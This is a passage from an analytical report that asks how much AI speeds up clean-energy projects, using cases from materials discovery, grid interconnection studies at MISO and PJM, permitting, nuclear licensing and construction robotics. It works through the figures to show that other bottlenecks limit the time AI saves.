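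Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found little evidence that GNoME had proposed compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. Many of its compounds contained scarce radioactive elements, which rules them out for almost any product.

Later systems start with the property that the user wants. Microsoft's MatterGen, described by Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) in *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, generates crystals this way. The team requested one with a certain resistance to compression, had a laboratory make it, and measured a value fairly close to the target, about 15% below it. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt then pointed out that the product matched a disordered compound known since the 1970s, so MatterGen also had a novelty problem.

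An earlier Microsoft project with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory got as far as building a prototype battery. Its software cut 32 million candidate materials to 18 in about 80 hours. One of them, a solid electrolyte (the part of a battery that carries charged atoms between the two electrodes), could use up to 70% less lithium than existing kinds. The project took nearly nine months to produce a working prototype, and most of that time went to work other than screening.

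None of these papers reported a product on sale. Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who led the GNoME work, co-founded Periodic Labs in 2025 with $300 million to build automated laboratories, which suggests that he now sees experiments as the scarce resource. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* makes a similar point about the whole economy. It cites research which found that American firms still get as many ideas from each research dollar as before, and still grow when they have them, but that other trends slow their growth. If so, many more ideas would not reverse those trends. This is evidence about the growth of firms, however, and only weak evidence about any particular technology.

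Computer-designed materials reached the market before today's AI. Around the start of the century, the American firm QuesTek used computers to design a corrosion-resistant steel for aircraft landing gear. The steel first flew in 2010, on a T-38 jet. Roughly ten years was fast for a part that must not break, and much of that time went on testing and certification.

### From a laboratory cell to a battery factory

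A new battery material is usually first tested in a coin cell, a button-sized battery that a researcher assembles by hand with a few milligrams of the material. The next step is a larger cell with many layers, where new faults appear, such as swelling or uneven coatings. A pilot line then makes cells by the thousand. Carmakers test several generations of samples, first for basic performance and later for how well they withstand heat, crashes and years of use. Meanwhile, the battery company needs a factory, and a supplier that can make the material by the tonne.

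Ageing tests alone can take most of a year. A battery cell that takes three hours to charge and three to discharge completes four cycles a day, so 1,000 cycles take 250 days. If the material fails, testing starts again with the next version.

AI can shorten this part too. In *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning*, Attia, Grover and colleagues (2020) looked for which of 224 ways of fast-charging a cell made it last longest. Their software predicted each cell's lifetime from its first 100 cycles and used the predictions to choose the next experiments. The search took 16 days instead of more than 500. But the software had learned from cells of the same type, and a new material might wear out differently. A carmaker offering an eight-year guarantee would presumably still want some full-length tests.

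Lithium iron phosphate shows how long the later steps can last. John Goodenough's group at the University of Texas reported in 1997 that it could serve as a battery material. It is cheap and safe and needs no nickel or cobalt. By 2024 it supplied nearly half of the world's electric-car batteries by capacity, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2025*. Those 27 years included some work that AI might have sped up. The material conducts electricity badly, so researchers had to learn to coat its particles with carbon. It also stores less energy than its rivals, so companies redesigned the battery pack to fit more of it into a car. Patent disputes and building factories in China also took time, and a faster search for materials would not have shortened either.

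A new factory can fail even when it uses a familiar material. The Swedish battery maker Northvolt produced its first cell in late 2021 with a well-known chemistry. It never got close to its planned output, BMW cancelled a €2 billion order in 2024, and the company went bankrupt in 2025.

### Copper in Zambia

Electric cars and power lines also need copper, and the California company KoBold Metals uses AI to look for it. Its software produces many possible pictures of the rock underground that fit the measurements so far. Geologists then drill where a new sample would best show which pictures are wrong.

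KoBold's best-known project is Mingomba, a large, rich deposit in Zambia's copper belt. Earlier owners had already drilled there, although people often describe it as a discovery made by AI. When KoBold bought into the project in 2022, the deposit was estimated to hold 247 million tonnes of rock containing 3.64% copper, or about 9 million tonnes of metal. After doing its own drilling, KoBold announced in 2024 that the deposit was bigger and richer than that. It has aimed to start production in the early 2030s, about a decade after it bought in. The ore lies deep, so miners will have to sink shafts to reach it.

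A decade from discovery to production would be quick for a mine. *Discovery to production averages 15.7 years for 127 mines* (Manalo, 2023) counts only the time after discovery. A search that took one year instead of ten would not shorten those 15.7 years, but the mine would still open nine years earlier, unless someone would have found the deposit sooner anyway.

AI may help more after the discovery. The International Energy Agency's *The Role of Critical Minerals in Clean Energy Transitions* (2021) gave a similar average of about 16.5 years, including roughly 12 years of exploration and feasibility studies before construction. Much of that work is drilling to find out how much metal there is. If a rig drills 30 metres a day, a 1,500-metre hole takes 50 days, and six rigs need 500 days to drill 60 such holes. If software chose the sites well enough that 30 holes gave the same confidence,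 the drilling would finish 250 days sooner.

Halving the full 12 years would cut the total to 10.5 years and open the average mine 1.6 times as fast. Companies probably can't achieve this, because they also spend those years waiting for permits, investors and better metal prices. The Resolution deposit in Arizona, one of the largest known bodies of copper ore, lies beneath land that the Apache people hold sacred. It was discovered in 1995 and had produced no copper thirty years later.

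### Fusion

Fusion power would come from joining light atoms together, as the sun does. The most developed fusion machine, the tokamak, uses magnets to hold an extremely hot gas, called a plasma, inside a ring-shaped chamber. The plasma is hard to control, but AI has led to real advances. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) trained a controller in a simulator and then used it to run 19 magnet coils on a Swiss tokamak. It held the plasma in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. In *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024) used AI on an American tokamak to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it.

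Better control could save a lot of experimental time, since each failed run takes up machine time and can damage the machine's walls. In 2025, Google DeepMind also began working with Commonwealth Fusion Systems to simulate SPARC, Commonwealth's test reactor, before it runs. Operators could then start with settings that have a good chance of working.

But somebody has to build the reactor first, and ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, has been under construction since 2010. Workers found that sections of its chamber did not fit together accurately enough to weld, and that cooling pipes had cracked. In 2024 the project postponed the start of research to 2034 and the use of full fusion fuel to 2039.

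A power plant also needs walls that survive years of bombardment by fast neutrons, which knock atoms out of place and make metals brittle. No existing facility can reproduce that bombardment at full strength on large samples. Spain is building one in Granada, called IFMIF-DONES. If it delivers neutrons at the same rate as a power plant would, a sample needs five years there to show what five years in a plant would do to it. AI could suggest better alloys and reduce the number worth testing. A developer could also accept more risk, open the plant with a wall that might not last, and plan to replace it often. (A plant needs a licence too, which the next section takes up.)

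SPARC is much smaller than ITER because its magnets use a better material. In 1986 and 1987 physicists discovered ceramics that carry electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures, and in stronger magnetic fields, than earlier superconductors. The fusion power that a cubic metre of plasma can produce rises roughly with the fourth power of the field, so doubling the field gives about 16 times the power. SPARC's plasma should have about a fortieth of the volume of ITER's.

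Commonwealth Fusion Systems and MIT first tested a large magnet of this kind in 2021, 34 years after the discovery. The ceramic is brittle, and manufacturers had to learn to put thin layers of it on metal tape and to make thousands of kilometres of that tape. The discovery was slow to reach a reactor, but it removed far more construction work than better management of an ITER-sized machine could have.

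### Searching for things that need less building

The same thinking applies to batteries. Sodium-ion cells replace lithium with cheaper sodium, and companies can make many of them on lithium-ion production lines with modest changes. Batteries with solid electrolytes and lithium-metal electrodes promise more energy for their weight, but usually need new equipment. An AI search could include this difference among its criteria. The years below are invented for illustration:

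| | Search | Testing | Factory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search, new factory | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Search ten times faster, new factory | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Search ten times faster, existing factories | 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 4.5 |

The faster search makes the whole process 1.6 times as fast. Restricting the search to materials that suit existing factories raises that to 2.7 times. Such a material would probably also spread faster once it was ready, because many manufacturers could switch to it at the same time.

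Considering only materials that existing factories can make may rule out the best one. A company that needs better batteries within five years should probably accept that, but a government planning for 2050 has more reason to pay for a new factory.

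## Is AI shortening permits, licences and grid studies?

Even when existing factories can make a battery, it needs permission to connect to the grid. A large power plant usually needs environmental permits too. Much of the work behind these approvals is calculating, reading and writing, so AI ought to help. The best evidence so far comes from two American grid operators that have adopted new software and publish the dates of their studies.

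### What a grid connection study does

Grid operators now mostly study proposed plants in groups. Engineers start with a computer model of the grid as they expect it to look when the plants open. They add the plants in the group, earlier plants still waiting, and the grid upgrades those earlier plants need. Then they set each plant's output by fixed rules.

Next, a program solves the power flow, meaning it calculates how much power each line carries and the voltage at each point. It repeats the calculation with each piece of equipment out of service in turn, because the grid must survive such failures. If a line overloads, the engineers choose an upgrade, such as a thicker wire, add it to the model and run the calculation again. Once the overloads are gone, they divide the cost of the upgrades among the plants that made them necessary.

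Suppose a line can carry 300 megawatts and already carries 290. Plant A would add 40 megawatts and plant B would add 20, so the line needs a $12 million upgrade. If they share the cost in proportion to what they add, A pays $8 million and B pays $4 million. Then A's developer drops out. The line would have to carry 310 megawatts, so it still needs the upgrade, and B's bill rises from $4 million to $12 million. B's developer may then drop out too.

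Each round of withdrawals therefore means more studies. The July edition of Lauver's *Cycle Schedule Update* (2026) lists the work PJM had to do after one round in mid-2026. Engineers had to remove the withdrawn plants from the models, rerun the power flow, and redo the short-circuit studies, which calculate the surge of current in a fault, and the stability studies, which test whether plants keep running in step after a disturbance. The May edition of *Cycle Schedule Update* (Lauver, 2026) reports that, for another group of projects, $173 million of upgrades lacked enough funding, while departing developers had forfeited only $133 million in deposits.

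### MISO's automated first phase

The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the grid in 15 states and the Canadian province of Manitoba. In 2025 it began using SUGAR, a program from the Pittsburgh firm Pearl Street Technologies, for the first of its three study phases. SUGAR builds the model, solves the power flow, finds the overloads, uses written rules to pick upgrades, tests them and splits the cost. It is closer to conventional engineering software than to a chatbot. Its methods draw on those used to simulate computer chips, according to MISO and Pearl Street's answers at a webinar run by ESIG, an association of power system engineers.

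MISO tested the SUGAR program by repeating the first phase of its 2021 studies. SUGAR matched 99.2% of the constraints (overloads and similar problems) that MISO's existing software had found. The original study had taken about 600 days from its official start to its final results. Westphal (2025), in *Accelerating the Interconnection Process with Advanced Software and Automation*, says SUGAR cut the time from months to days.

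Part of that saving probably comes from an uneven comparison. The 600 days presumably include time people spent correcting data, debating upgrades and waiting for each other, and a rerun could skip most of that. In live studies, MISO and the companies that own the lines still review all the results. But the software has helped with live studies too. MISO finished the first phase for its 2022 applicants in July 2025, which Westphal credits to SUGAR, and planned to start on the 2023 applicants in August.

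The first phase is only part of the process:

| Step at MISO | Days in the official schedule | Automated with SUGAR? |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: first study and rough costs | 100 | Yes |
| Phase 2: revised study and design of the connection | 105 | No |
| Phase 3: final study and design of grid upgrades | 60 | No |
| Negotiating the connection agreement | 108 | No |
| Total | 373 | |

If SUGAR cut the first phase from 100 days to 10, the official schedule would shrink to 283 days, making the process 1.3 times as fast. In practice, MISO has been taking three to four years. If the whole process takes three and a half years, or about 1,280 days, and the first phase takes 600 of them, cutting that phase to 10 days would leave about 690 days. The process would be 1.9 times as fast but still take almost twice as long as MISO's one-year target.

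As of late 2025, MISO had no plans to use SUGAR in the later phases. Those phases include stability studies and studies of the effects on neighbouring grids, which the program does not automate. MISO hopes to finish the first phase quickly enough to leave more time for the others.

SUGAR might save more time indirectly, by showing developers their likely costs sooner. Those with weak projects could then leave before other projects' costs depend on them. Westphal blames much of the backlog on developers who dropped out late from the 2019 to 2021 groups, which forced MISO to redo studies before it could process later groups. However, a developer may also leave late because a county refuses a permit or a customer pulls out, and faster power-flow calculations can't prevent that.

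The whole process has not yet clearly become faster. In February 2025 MISO aimed to cut it to one year by its 2028 group, according to S&P Global (2025). That October, Westphal said it still took three to four years. On 20 November 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates most American grid operators, approved more rule changes to help MISO clear its older groups. MISO had warned that groups totalling about 125 gigawatts would otherwise be delayed, according to *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* (Howland, 2026).

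MISO has also capped the amount of new capacity it will study each year and now asks developers for more money and better proof that they control their sites. If its study time does fall to one year, SUGAR will be only part of the reason.

### PJM's application reader

PJM is using AI for an earlier step, checking whether developers have filled in their applications properly. An application can run to 6,000 pages. It must show that the developer controls enough land, its engineering drawings must match the form, and some documents need a handwritten signature. HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project, reads the documents and flags possible problems for staff. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog*, an article paid for by Google, reports that this kind of check takes minutes instead of weeks.

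HyperQ was first used on a large scale in spring 2026. By the 27 April deadline, developers had submitted 811 projects totalling 220 gigawatts, according to PJM (2026). On 3 August, PJM announced that it had accepted 715 of them. The first study phase began on 28 September with 617 projects totalling 169 gigawatts, according to PJM Inside Lines' *Over 600 Projects Enter Phase 1 of PJM’s New Interconnection Process* (2026).

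Even with HyperQ, which can read an application in minutes, the review took about three months, and the studies began five months after the deadline. When PJM finds a fault, the developer has to correct it and PJM has to check it again. Staff also meet to discuss the scope of the projects. PJM published its grid model a month before the studies began so that developers could decide whether to stay in the process. HyperQ may still have made the review faster or let fewer people do it.

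PJM does not appear to have published a measured time saving by early December 2026. Utility Dive reported that when PJM announced the project, its executive Aftab Khan said it was too early to estimate one. In August 2026 PJM still planned to evaluate the tool over the whole study process, which should end in 2028. In October, Khan wrote in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (2026) that HyperQ was freeing staff for other tasks, but he gave no figure. On 2 December, Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster* said PJM and the utility Duke Energy were finding success with AI in parts of the connection process.

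Even AI that read applications perfectly would do little to make projects open sooner. The average PJM project that opened in 2025 had applied more than eight years earlier, according to RMI, a clean-energy research group. Removing the entire five months between the application deadline and the first study would have shortened that time by about 5%. The gain could be larger if engineers who used to check land documents now run grid studies.

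### How much did the new rules do?

PJM used to study requests largely in the order they arrived. Since 2023 it has studied them in groups, and developers have had to put down deposits and prove they control their sites. The first group took 668 days, compared with more than five years for a typical project under the old system, according to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources* (2025). PJM finished that group's studies in September 2025, seven months before HyperQ's first big job, so HyperQ can't have caused the improvement.

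The 668 days don't include the time developers had already waited for their group to start. Most of the projects in the next group entered PJM's queue between October 2020 and March 2021, according to PJM's *Transition Cycle 2, Phase II System Impact Study Results* (2026). PJM expects to finish processing them in early 2027, about six years later.

The success rate also depends on the stage at which counting starts. Energy-Storage.news reports that 35% of the capacity in the 668-day group received agreements, up from 20% under the old system. But RMI starts with the original applications, which totalled more than 100 gigawatts. Of that capacity, 40 gigawatts reached the first study and 17 received draft agreements, a success rate of at most 17%. The stricter rules may have removed weak projects earlier without getting many more plants approved.

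The national evidence is mixed. In June 2026, Advanced Energy United's *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* credited grid operators with hiring staff, automating studies and clearing backlogs. But it found no evidence yet that they were processing requests faster, Howland reported. Interconnection.fyi found shorter waits for plants opening in early 2026, but those plants had usually finished their grid studies years before. The shorter waits therefore don't contradict the report, and they are almost no evidence about the effects of SUGAR or HyperQ.

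The time before withdrawal is a more up-to-date measure. Interconnection.fyi found that developers who withdrew in the first half of 2026 had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. It credits FERC's reforms, but the median may also have fallen because so many old projects left in 2025 that those remaining were younger. However, PJM cancelled 353 old requests in May 2026, which should have pushed the median up. So at least part of the fall is probably due to developers withdrawing sooner, which should mean fewer repeated studies later.

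In November, PJM asked FERC to approve another rule change, which would cut the projected interconnection time from two years to one (PJM Inside Lines, 2026, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*). PJM would study power plants and large customers such as data centres together, require more money earlier, and run quick rounds of analysis before developers have to commit. Those early rounds may depend on fast software, because they are useful only if the results arrive soon. PJM asked for a decision within 120 days, or by mid-March 2027. The Corporate Energy Buyers Association expects the plan to slow down new plants and new customers, as its transmission director argued in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller, 2026).

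A different rule could remove some restudies. Advanced Energy United recommends a clear and predictable entry fee. If plants A and B in the earlier example each paid a fixed fee, A's departure would not change B's bill. If the fees did not cover the upgrades, someone else, probably electricity customers, would have to pay the difference. Clean Air Task Force describes another option, used in Texas, in which the developer pays only for the direct connection and the grid company pays the rest of the upfront cost.

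Comparing the April 2026 group with the 668-day group could help separate HyperQ's effect from that of the rules, since the earlier group went through a similar process without HyperQ. The comparison will be rough, because the new group entered its first study with 617 projects and the earlier one with 306. If the new group still finishes in much less than 668 days, that would be good evidence that the new tools save time, provided PJM doesn't change the rules halfway through.

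### Signed agreements without power plants

By the end of September 2026, 49 gigawatts of projects in PJM had signed agreements but were not yet running. PJM connected about 2.1 gigawatts in 2025 by early December, according to Energy-Storage.news, and about 3 gigawatts over the full year, by Embert's count. At 3 gigawatts a year, connecting these projects alone would take about 16 years.

MISO has a similar backlog. In October 2025 it had 404 projects, totalling 59 gigawatts, that had signed agreements but were not yet supplying power. A little over 7 gigawatts came online in 2024, though its head of planning thought the region needed roughly 20. Faster studies would let MISO approve more plants, but at the 2024 pace, those it had already approved would take about eight years to come online.

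Many of these projects aren't late. A plant whose developer signed last month can't be running yet, and the batteries in PJM's 668-day group are scheduled to open between May 2027 and February 2030. But permits and equipment shortages still hold up many others, according to PJM Inside Lines. Advanced Energy United calls the delays after signing "both persistent and opaque" and wants grid operators to report more about how upgrades are being built.

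Equipment shortages can also disrupt grid studies. One developer got a $2 billion gas plant into PJM's fast-track review, then asked to change the project because of a gas turbine backlog. PJM opposed the request as unfair to other developers (Howland, 2026, *PJM opposes waiver for $2B gas-fired plant in fast-track interconnection review*).

Still, a faster grid study can bring later steps forward, because many developers won't order expensive equipment or sign a contract to sell power until they know what the connection will cost. If the study is delaying the order, a developer who gets the results a year sooner can join the manufacturer's waiting list a year sooner. But the developer will gain less than a year if the list has grown because others also got their results sooner.

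### Environmental reviews

Before a US federal agency approves a project likely to do significant environmental harm, it has to write an environmental impact statement. For statements finished from 2010 to 2018, the median time from the first official notice to the final decision was about three and a half years. Besides drafting the statement, the agency has to consult tribes and the public, and biologists may have to survey birds in the right season.

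The Energy Department has funded PermitAI, a set of tools from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that search old reviews and help staff sort public comments. Energy Central's *Enhancing US Power Grid by using AI to Accelerate Permitting* summarises a policy proposal to extend such tools to states and local governments. The proposal also covers SolarAPP+, which automatically checks permit applications for rooftop solar.

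SolarAPP+ has a longer record. Home solar projects that used it typically passed final inspection two to three weeks sooner than those that went through the ordinary process. However, it checks standard designs against the building code, and rooftop solar doesn't require a wildlife survey. PermitAI's task is harder, and its developers haven't yet shown how many months it cuts from a complete review.

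SunZia's second federal review, which took 38 months, gives an idea of the most time AI could save on a large project. If sorting comments and drafting had taken a quarter of that time, software that did both instantly would have saved at most nine and a half months, making the review 1.3 times as fast. The quarter is a guess, and the saving would have been smaller if surveys and negotiations were going on at the same time.

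New legal deadlines will make it hard to measure any time AI saves. A 2023 US law generally gives agencies two years for an environmental impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, and limits the number of pages in both. The median time for an impact statement had already fallen to a little over two years in 2024, before agencies made much use of AI for drafting. In April 2025 the Interior Department introduced emergency procedures for some energy and mining projects, which allow about 28 days for an impact statement and 14 for an assessment. A month later it approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review.

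The department shortened the review from a year to 11 days by deciding to spend less time on it, which required no new AI system. Critics said this left the public almost no chance to take part. An agency facing a deadline can also ask a developer to finish the surveys before the agency publishes the first notice, so the official review gets shorter while the project takes as long as before.

In 2025 the British government announced Extract, a tool built with Google's Gemini model that turns old planning documents and maps into digital records. In trials it took about three minutes per record, compared with one to two hours by hand. Two hours is less than half a percent of the working time in the 13 weeks that English councils normally have to decide on a large development, although one case may draw on many records. Extract could help more by showing a developer early on that a site has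 a protected tree or is in a conservation area.

### Nuclear licences

Nuclear licensing requires a lot of writing. The American company NuScale submitted about 12,000 pages to get its small reactor approved, and made another 2 million pages available to the regulator. By its own count, the application took more than 2 million hours of work. NuScale applied at the end of 2016 and received certification in January 2023. That November, the company and its first customers cancelled their planned plant after the expected cost of its power rose sharply. A faster licence might have helped, but the plant would still have been expensive to build.

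In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory and Microsoft announced an AI tool that drafts the engineering and safety reports needed for reactor applications. It compiles material from existing documents, and engineers check and correct the result. The tool should save many hours of writing, but the applicant still has to convince the regulator that the reactor is safe, which may require experiments, for example on a new fuel.

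The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is also working to new deadlines, after a presidential order in May 2025 told it to decide on new reactor applications within 18 months. The commission had planned to spend about 27 months reviewing TerraPower's application to build a reactor in Kemmerer, Wyoming, but finished its safety evaluation in December 2025, after about 18 months. Political pressure, extra attention from staff and early talks with the company are all plausible reasons, and anyone who credits AI with the shorter review would have to rule them out first.

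The nine months may also have little effect on the opening date. TerraPower started building the non-nuclear parts in June 2024, long before it had the permit, and was already aiming to finish around 2030. Because construction and review overlapped, only part of the review time added to the schedule. The company also needs an operating licence before it can start the reactor.

Recent rule changes probably save more time for the fusion plants in the last section than any drafting tool does. In 2023 the American regulator decided to treat fusion machines more like particle accelerators than nuclear reactors, and Britain passed a law exempting them from nuclear site licences. Fusion can't have a runaway chain reaction, so the regulators saw no need for the full reactor rules. Developers in both countries can now skip much of the paperwork that NuScale had to produce.

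### When applications and objections are cheap to write

AI can also slow approvals. If a model invents a source or misses a protected species, opponents may have grounds to sue. A White House health report in May 2025 cited several studies that did not exist, a typical mistake in AI-generated text. A similar mistake in an impact statement could force the agency to redo part of the work.

American agencies won about 80% of the environmental-review cases that reached appeals courts from 2013 to 2022, according to the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting. The cases ended on average 4.2 years after the agency's approval.

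If an AI draft saves six months and a lawsuit would delay the project by four years, the draft saves time on average only when it raises the chance of such a lawsuit by less than 12.5 percentage points (0.5 divided by 4). That margin is large enough that even a somewhat error-prone tool could save time. The margin may have grown since May 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on environmental reviews. A second AI system that checks every citation and looks for gaps could make a lawsuit less likely than it was with human drafting.

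The number of documents is harder to control. A developer who once paid consultants for months of work on one application may soon produce ten for the same price. PJM's deposits and land requirements guard against this, because AI doesn't make land cheaper. PJM still received 811 applications in April 2026 under those rules, and it could raise the deposits if too many of the projects turned out to be speculative.

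Governments can't protect themselves from objections in the same way without shutting out people with good reasons to object. In 2025 a British company called Objector began charging £45 for AI-written objections to planning applications. The service searches an application for weak points and ranks possible grounds for refusal. American agencies have to respond to the substantive comments they receive on a draft impact statement, so a thousand distinct, well-argued letters could take far more work to answer than a thousand copies of the same one.

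AI can help officials group and answer those letters, and some of the objections will be useful. At SunZia, for example, local people might have pointed out the overlooked corridors years earlier. A developer could also use AI to look for likely objections before choosing a route, when moving a line costs much less than after the permit application.

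## Can AI speed up the building work itself?

AI now controls some construction machines, and a solar farm in Victoria, Australia, gives an idea of how much time this could save. The builders of Goorambat East, a 250-megawatt farm, tried out robots from several companies. They dug the first trench in November 2024 and handed over the working plant in June 2026, 19 months later, according to Renew Economy's *State’s biggest solar project, partially built by robots, is fully commissioned*.

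### Robots on solar farms

To build a large solar farm, crews usually drive steel piles into the ground, fix rails on top, lift hundreds of thousands of panels onto the rails and bolt them down. The American company Luminous brought a robot called LUMI to Goorambat East to do the lifting. LUMI uses cameras to find a panel and its place on the rail, then moves the panel there with a mechanical arm. One worker fastens it and another tightens the bolts.

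*Rise of the robots* (Hava, 2026) uses figures from Luminous to compare LUMI with a manual crew. Six people place 600 to 700 panels in a shift, while LUMI and two people might place 450. The crew with the robot is therefore slower overall but places about twice as many panels per worker. Luminous says the gain per worker reached 3.3 times towards the end of the trial. The crew of two does not include the technician who comes with each robot. Counting that technician reduces the gain on a 450-panel shift from about 2.1 times to 1.4.

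LUMI's trial covered 5,000 of the farm's roughly 500,000 panels, too few to affect the opening date much. But the farm's dates show how much time better robots could save. Crews placed the first panels around April 2025, according to Renew Economy, and were due to place the last by 3 October, according to pv magazine India's *Autonomous robot module installation trial fast tracks Victorian solar farm* (2025). Panels therefore took about six of the 19 months. Amdahl's law then gives:

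| Speed of placing panels | Months spent on panels | Months for the whole build | Speed-up of the build |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 6 | 19 | 1.00 |
| 2 times faster | 3 | 16 | 1.19 |
| 3.3 times faster | 1.8 | 14.8 | 1.28 |
| Instant | 0 | 13 | 1.46 |

The real savings would probably be smaller, because panels can't go up before the piles and rails are in place. More than eight months of the build came after the last panel was installed. The farm sent its first few megawatts to the grid in October 2025, then had to pass a series of "hold points", where tests had to show it was working properly before it could raise its output further. Faster robots wouldn't shorten those tests. A typical American plant takes 55 months to go from grid request to operation, and saving even the full three months would reduce that to 52, which is only 1.06 times as fast.

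Other companies also report large gains on single tasks:

| Robot | Task | Company's figure | Human crew | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximo | Placing panels | Up to 24 per worker per hour | A little over half as many | 100 megawatts at one site in California |
| Leapting | Placing panels | 60 an hour | A third to a fifth as many | Nearly 10,000 panels at Culcairn, New South Wales |
| Built Robotics | Driving piles | 300 a day with two workers | About 100 a day | Five projects by the builder Blattner |

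The Maximo figures come from Robotics & Automation News (2026) and the Leapting rates from CleanTechnica (2025). The pile-driving rate is an estimate that Built Robotics gave pv magazine (2023) when launching the machine. The project count comes from RoboticsTomorrow's *Blattner and Built Robotics Announce Contract to Improve Safety in Solar Construction* (2025).

Leapting's rate of 60 panels an hour, or 480 a day, looks too high as an average. The robot placed its 10,000 panels between early February and late April 2025, according to pv magazine Australia's *Leapting robot completes install of 10,000 PV modules* (2025). At the stated rate, that should have taken about 21 days. It took about 55 working days over eleven weeks, so the average was nearer 180 panels a day. Leapting also says it cut the project's timeline by 25%. But 10,000 panels are only about 2% of a 350-megawatt farm, so the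 25% can hardly apply to the whole farm.

Maximo is stronger evidence because four robots kept up the work across 100 megawatts of panels. AES, the power company that developed Maximo, claims it cuts panel installation time by up to 50% "on targeted scopes", which is consistent with the doubled output per worker.

Robots could also speed up adoption by making solar power cheaper, but the effect looks small so far. Hava reports that LUMI costs about as much as manual work. ARENA, the Australian government's renewable energy agency, is paying for trials at two solar farms. It hopes to make panel installation 3.5 times as efficient, and expects this to cut the cost of the electricity by at most 6.2%.

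Robots save more time where workers are scarce. Many of Australia's panel installers are backpackers, and builders struggle to find enough people willing to stay at a remote site for six months. If a job needs 60 people for six months and builders can find only 40, it takes nine months. Robots that doubled each person's output would cut that to four and a half months.

### Excavators without drivers

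Digging suits automation because an operator repeats the same movements for much of a long shift. Former Waymo engineers and executives started Bedrock Robotics, which fits excavators with sensors and a computer. At a 130-acre factory site in the American Southwest, where the contractor had about 700,000 cubic yards of earth and rock to move, Bedrock's machines loaded 65,000 cubic yards into trucks with human drivers, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*. In August 2026, Bedrock announced that its excavators were working with nobody in the cab at three sites, listed in BD+C's *Fully automated excavators deployed on construction jobsites*.

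Bedrock says its autonomous excavators are approaching human productivity, so they are presumably still slower than a good operator. According to The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage*, nobody has yet shown that they shorten a project's schedule.

They could still shorten it by working longer hours. Bedrock's chief executive told Construction Dive that he hopes to shorten schedules by digging at night. A machine that digs at 90% of an operator's speed for 20 hours moves 1.5 times as much earth as the operator moves in 12. But digging at night will still require human truck drivers until the trucks drive themselves too.

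Gravis Robotics, a Swiss rival, has machines in seven countries and reports up to 30% more output per operator, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). At an English quarry, one of its machines averaged 133 loading cycles an hour over two days, against a target of 100, according to Holcim UK's *autonomous tech trialled to boost safety and productivity*. The machine was feeding gravel into a hopper, which is easier than digging around pipes and other crews, and the target doesn't show how many cycles a human operator could complete.

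None of these companies says how much of a project's time earthmoving takes. If earthmoving takes three months of a two-year factory build, digging 1.5 times as fast saves one month and makes the whole build 1.04 times as fast. A dam or a road would gain more, because earthmoving is a larger share of the work.

### Software that plans the work

Scheduling software can affect every task on the site, whereas robots speed up one task at a time. ALICE, a program from ALICE Technologies, generates alternative schedules by varying the crews, equipment, materials, space and order of the work. A planner can then check, for example, whether a second crane would save enough time to justify its cost.

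The consultancy McKinsey, ALICE's business partner, reports that the program cut a data-centre company's baseline construction schedule by about 40%. A baseline is the plan before work starts, so this figure compares two plans, and the builders could still have finished late. The saving is also easier to achieve if the first plan was poor. Another customer cut 28 days from a highway project's timeline, according to ALICE Technologies' *McKinsey, ALICE announce alliance*.

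Other tools predict delays. nPlan, whose software learns from past projects, says one builder raised the accuracy of its forecasts for individual activities from 48% to 74% on a Boston hospital. On a British railway upgrade, engineers ran 80 risk analyses in six months, work that nPlan estimates would have taken one person three and a half years. Passengers benefit only if managers use the warnings to prevent a delay.

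Better scheduling may still have more potential than robots. The nuclear construction workers mentioned earlier were unproductive for three-quarters of their hours. If better planning cut that to half, each crew would get twice as much done without anybody working faster. None of the figures above shows a gain like that on a finished project. According to *Hyperscale Data Center Construction* (2026), an article in ThinkSet, a consultancy's magazine, AI should shorten schedules within the limits set by labour, regulation and physical conditions, but it probably won't remove those limits entirely.

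### Transformers, turbines and electricians

Even a perfect schedule depends on when the transformer arrives. Large transformers change the voltage between the grid and a power plant or factory. They typically take 80 to 120 weeks to arrive, and some of the biggest take three or four years, according to Data Center Frontier's *Project Stalled*. The large transformers that power plants need took 30 to 60 weeks to arrive before the pandemic and about 120 to 130 weeks by 2024.

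Suppose a solar farm needs 60 weeks of site work and a transformer that takes 120 weeks to arrive. If the developer orders the transformer on the day work starts, the site will be ready 60 weeks before it arrives. Even if robots halved the site work, the farm would open no sooner. The developer could order the transformer a year earlier, but might then have to pay a deposit before getting the permits.

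Manufacturers make most large transformers to order. Workers wind the coils largely by hand, stack thin sheets of special steel into a core, dry the insulation, and test the finished unit at high voltage. AI could speed up the design, which often differs from one customer to the next. But if a factory already has two years of orders to fill, finishing the drawings earlier won't get a transformer delivered much sooner.

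The wait for large gas turbines can be longer still. In December 2025 GE Vernova, one of the three main makers, expected to end the year with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations. It planned to raise output to about 20 gigawatts a year during 2026 and 24 by 2028. Building 80 gigawatts takes four years at 20 gigawatts a year and three years and four months at 24, so the higher rate would shorten the wait for the last customer in line by eight months.

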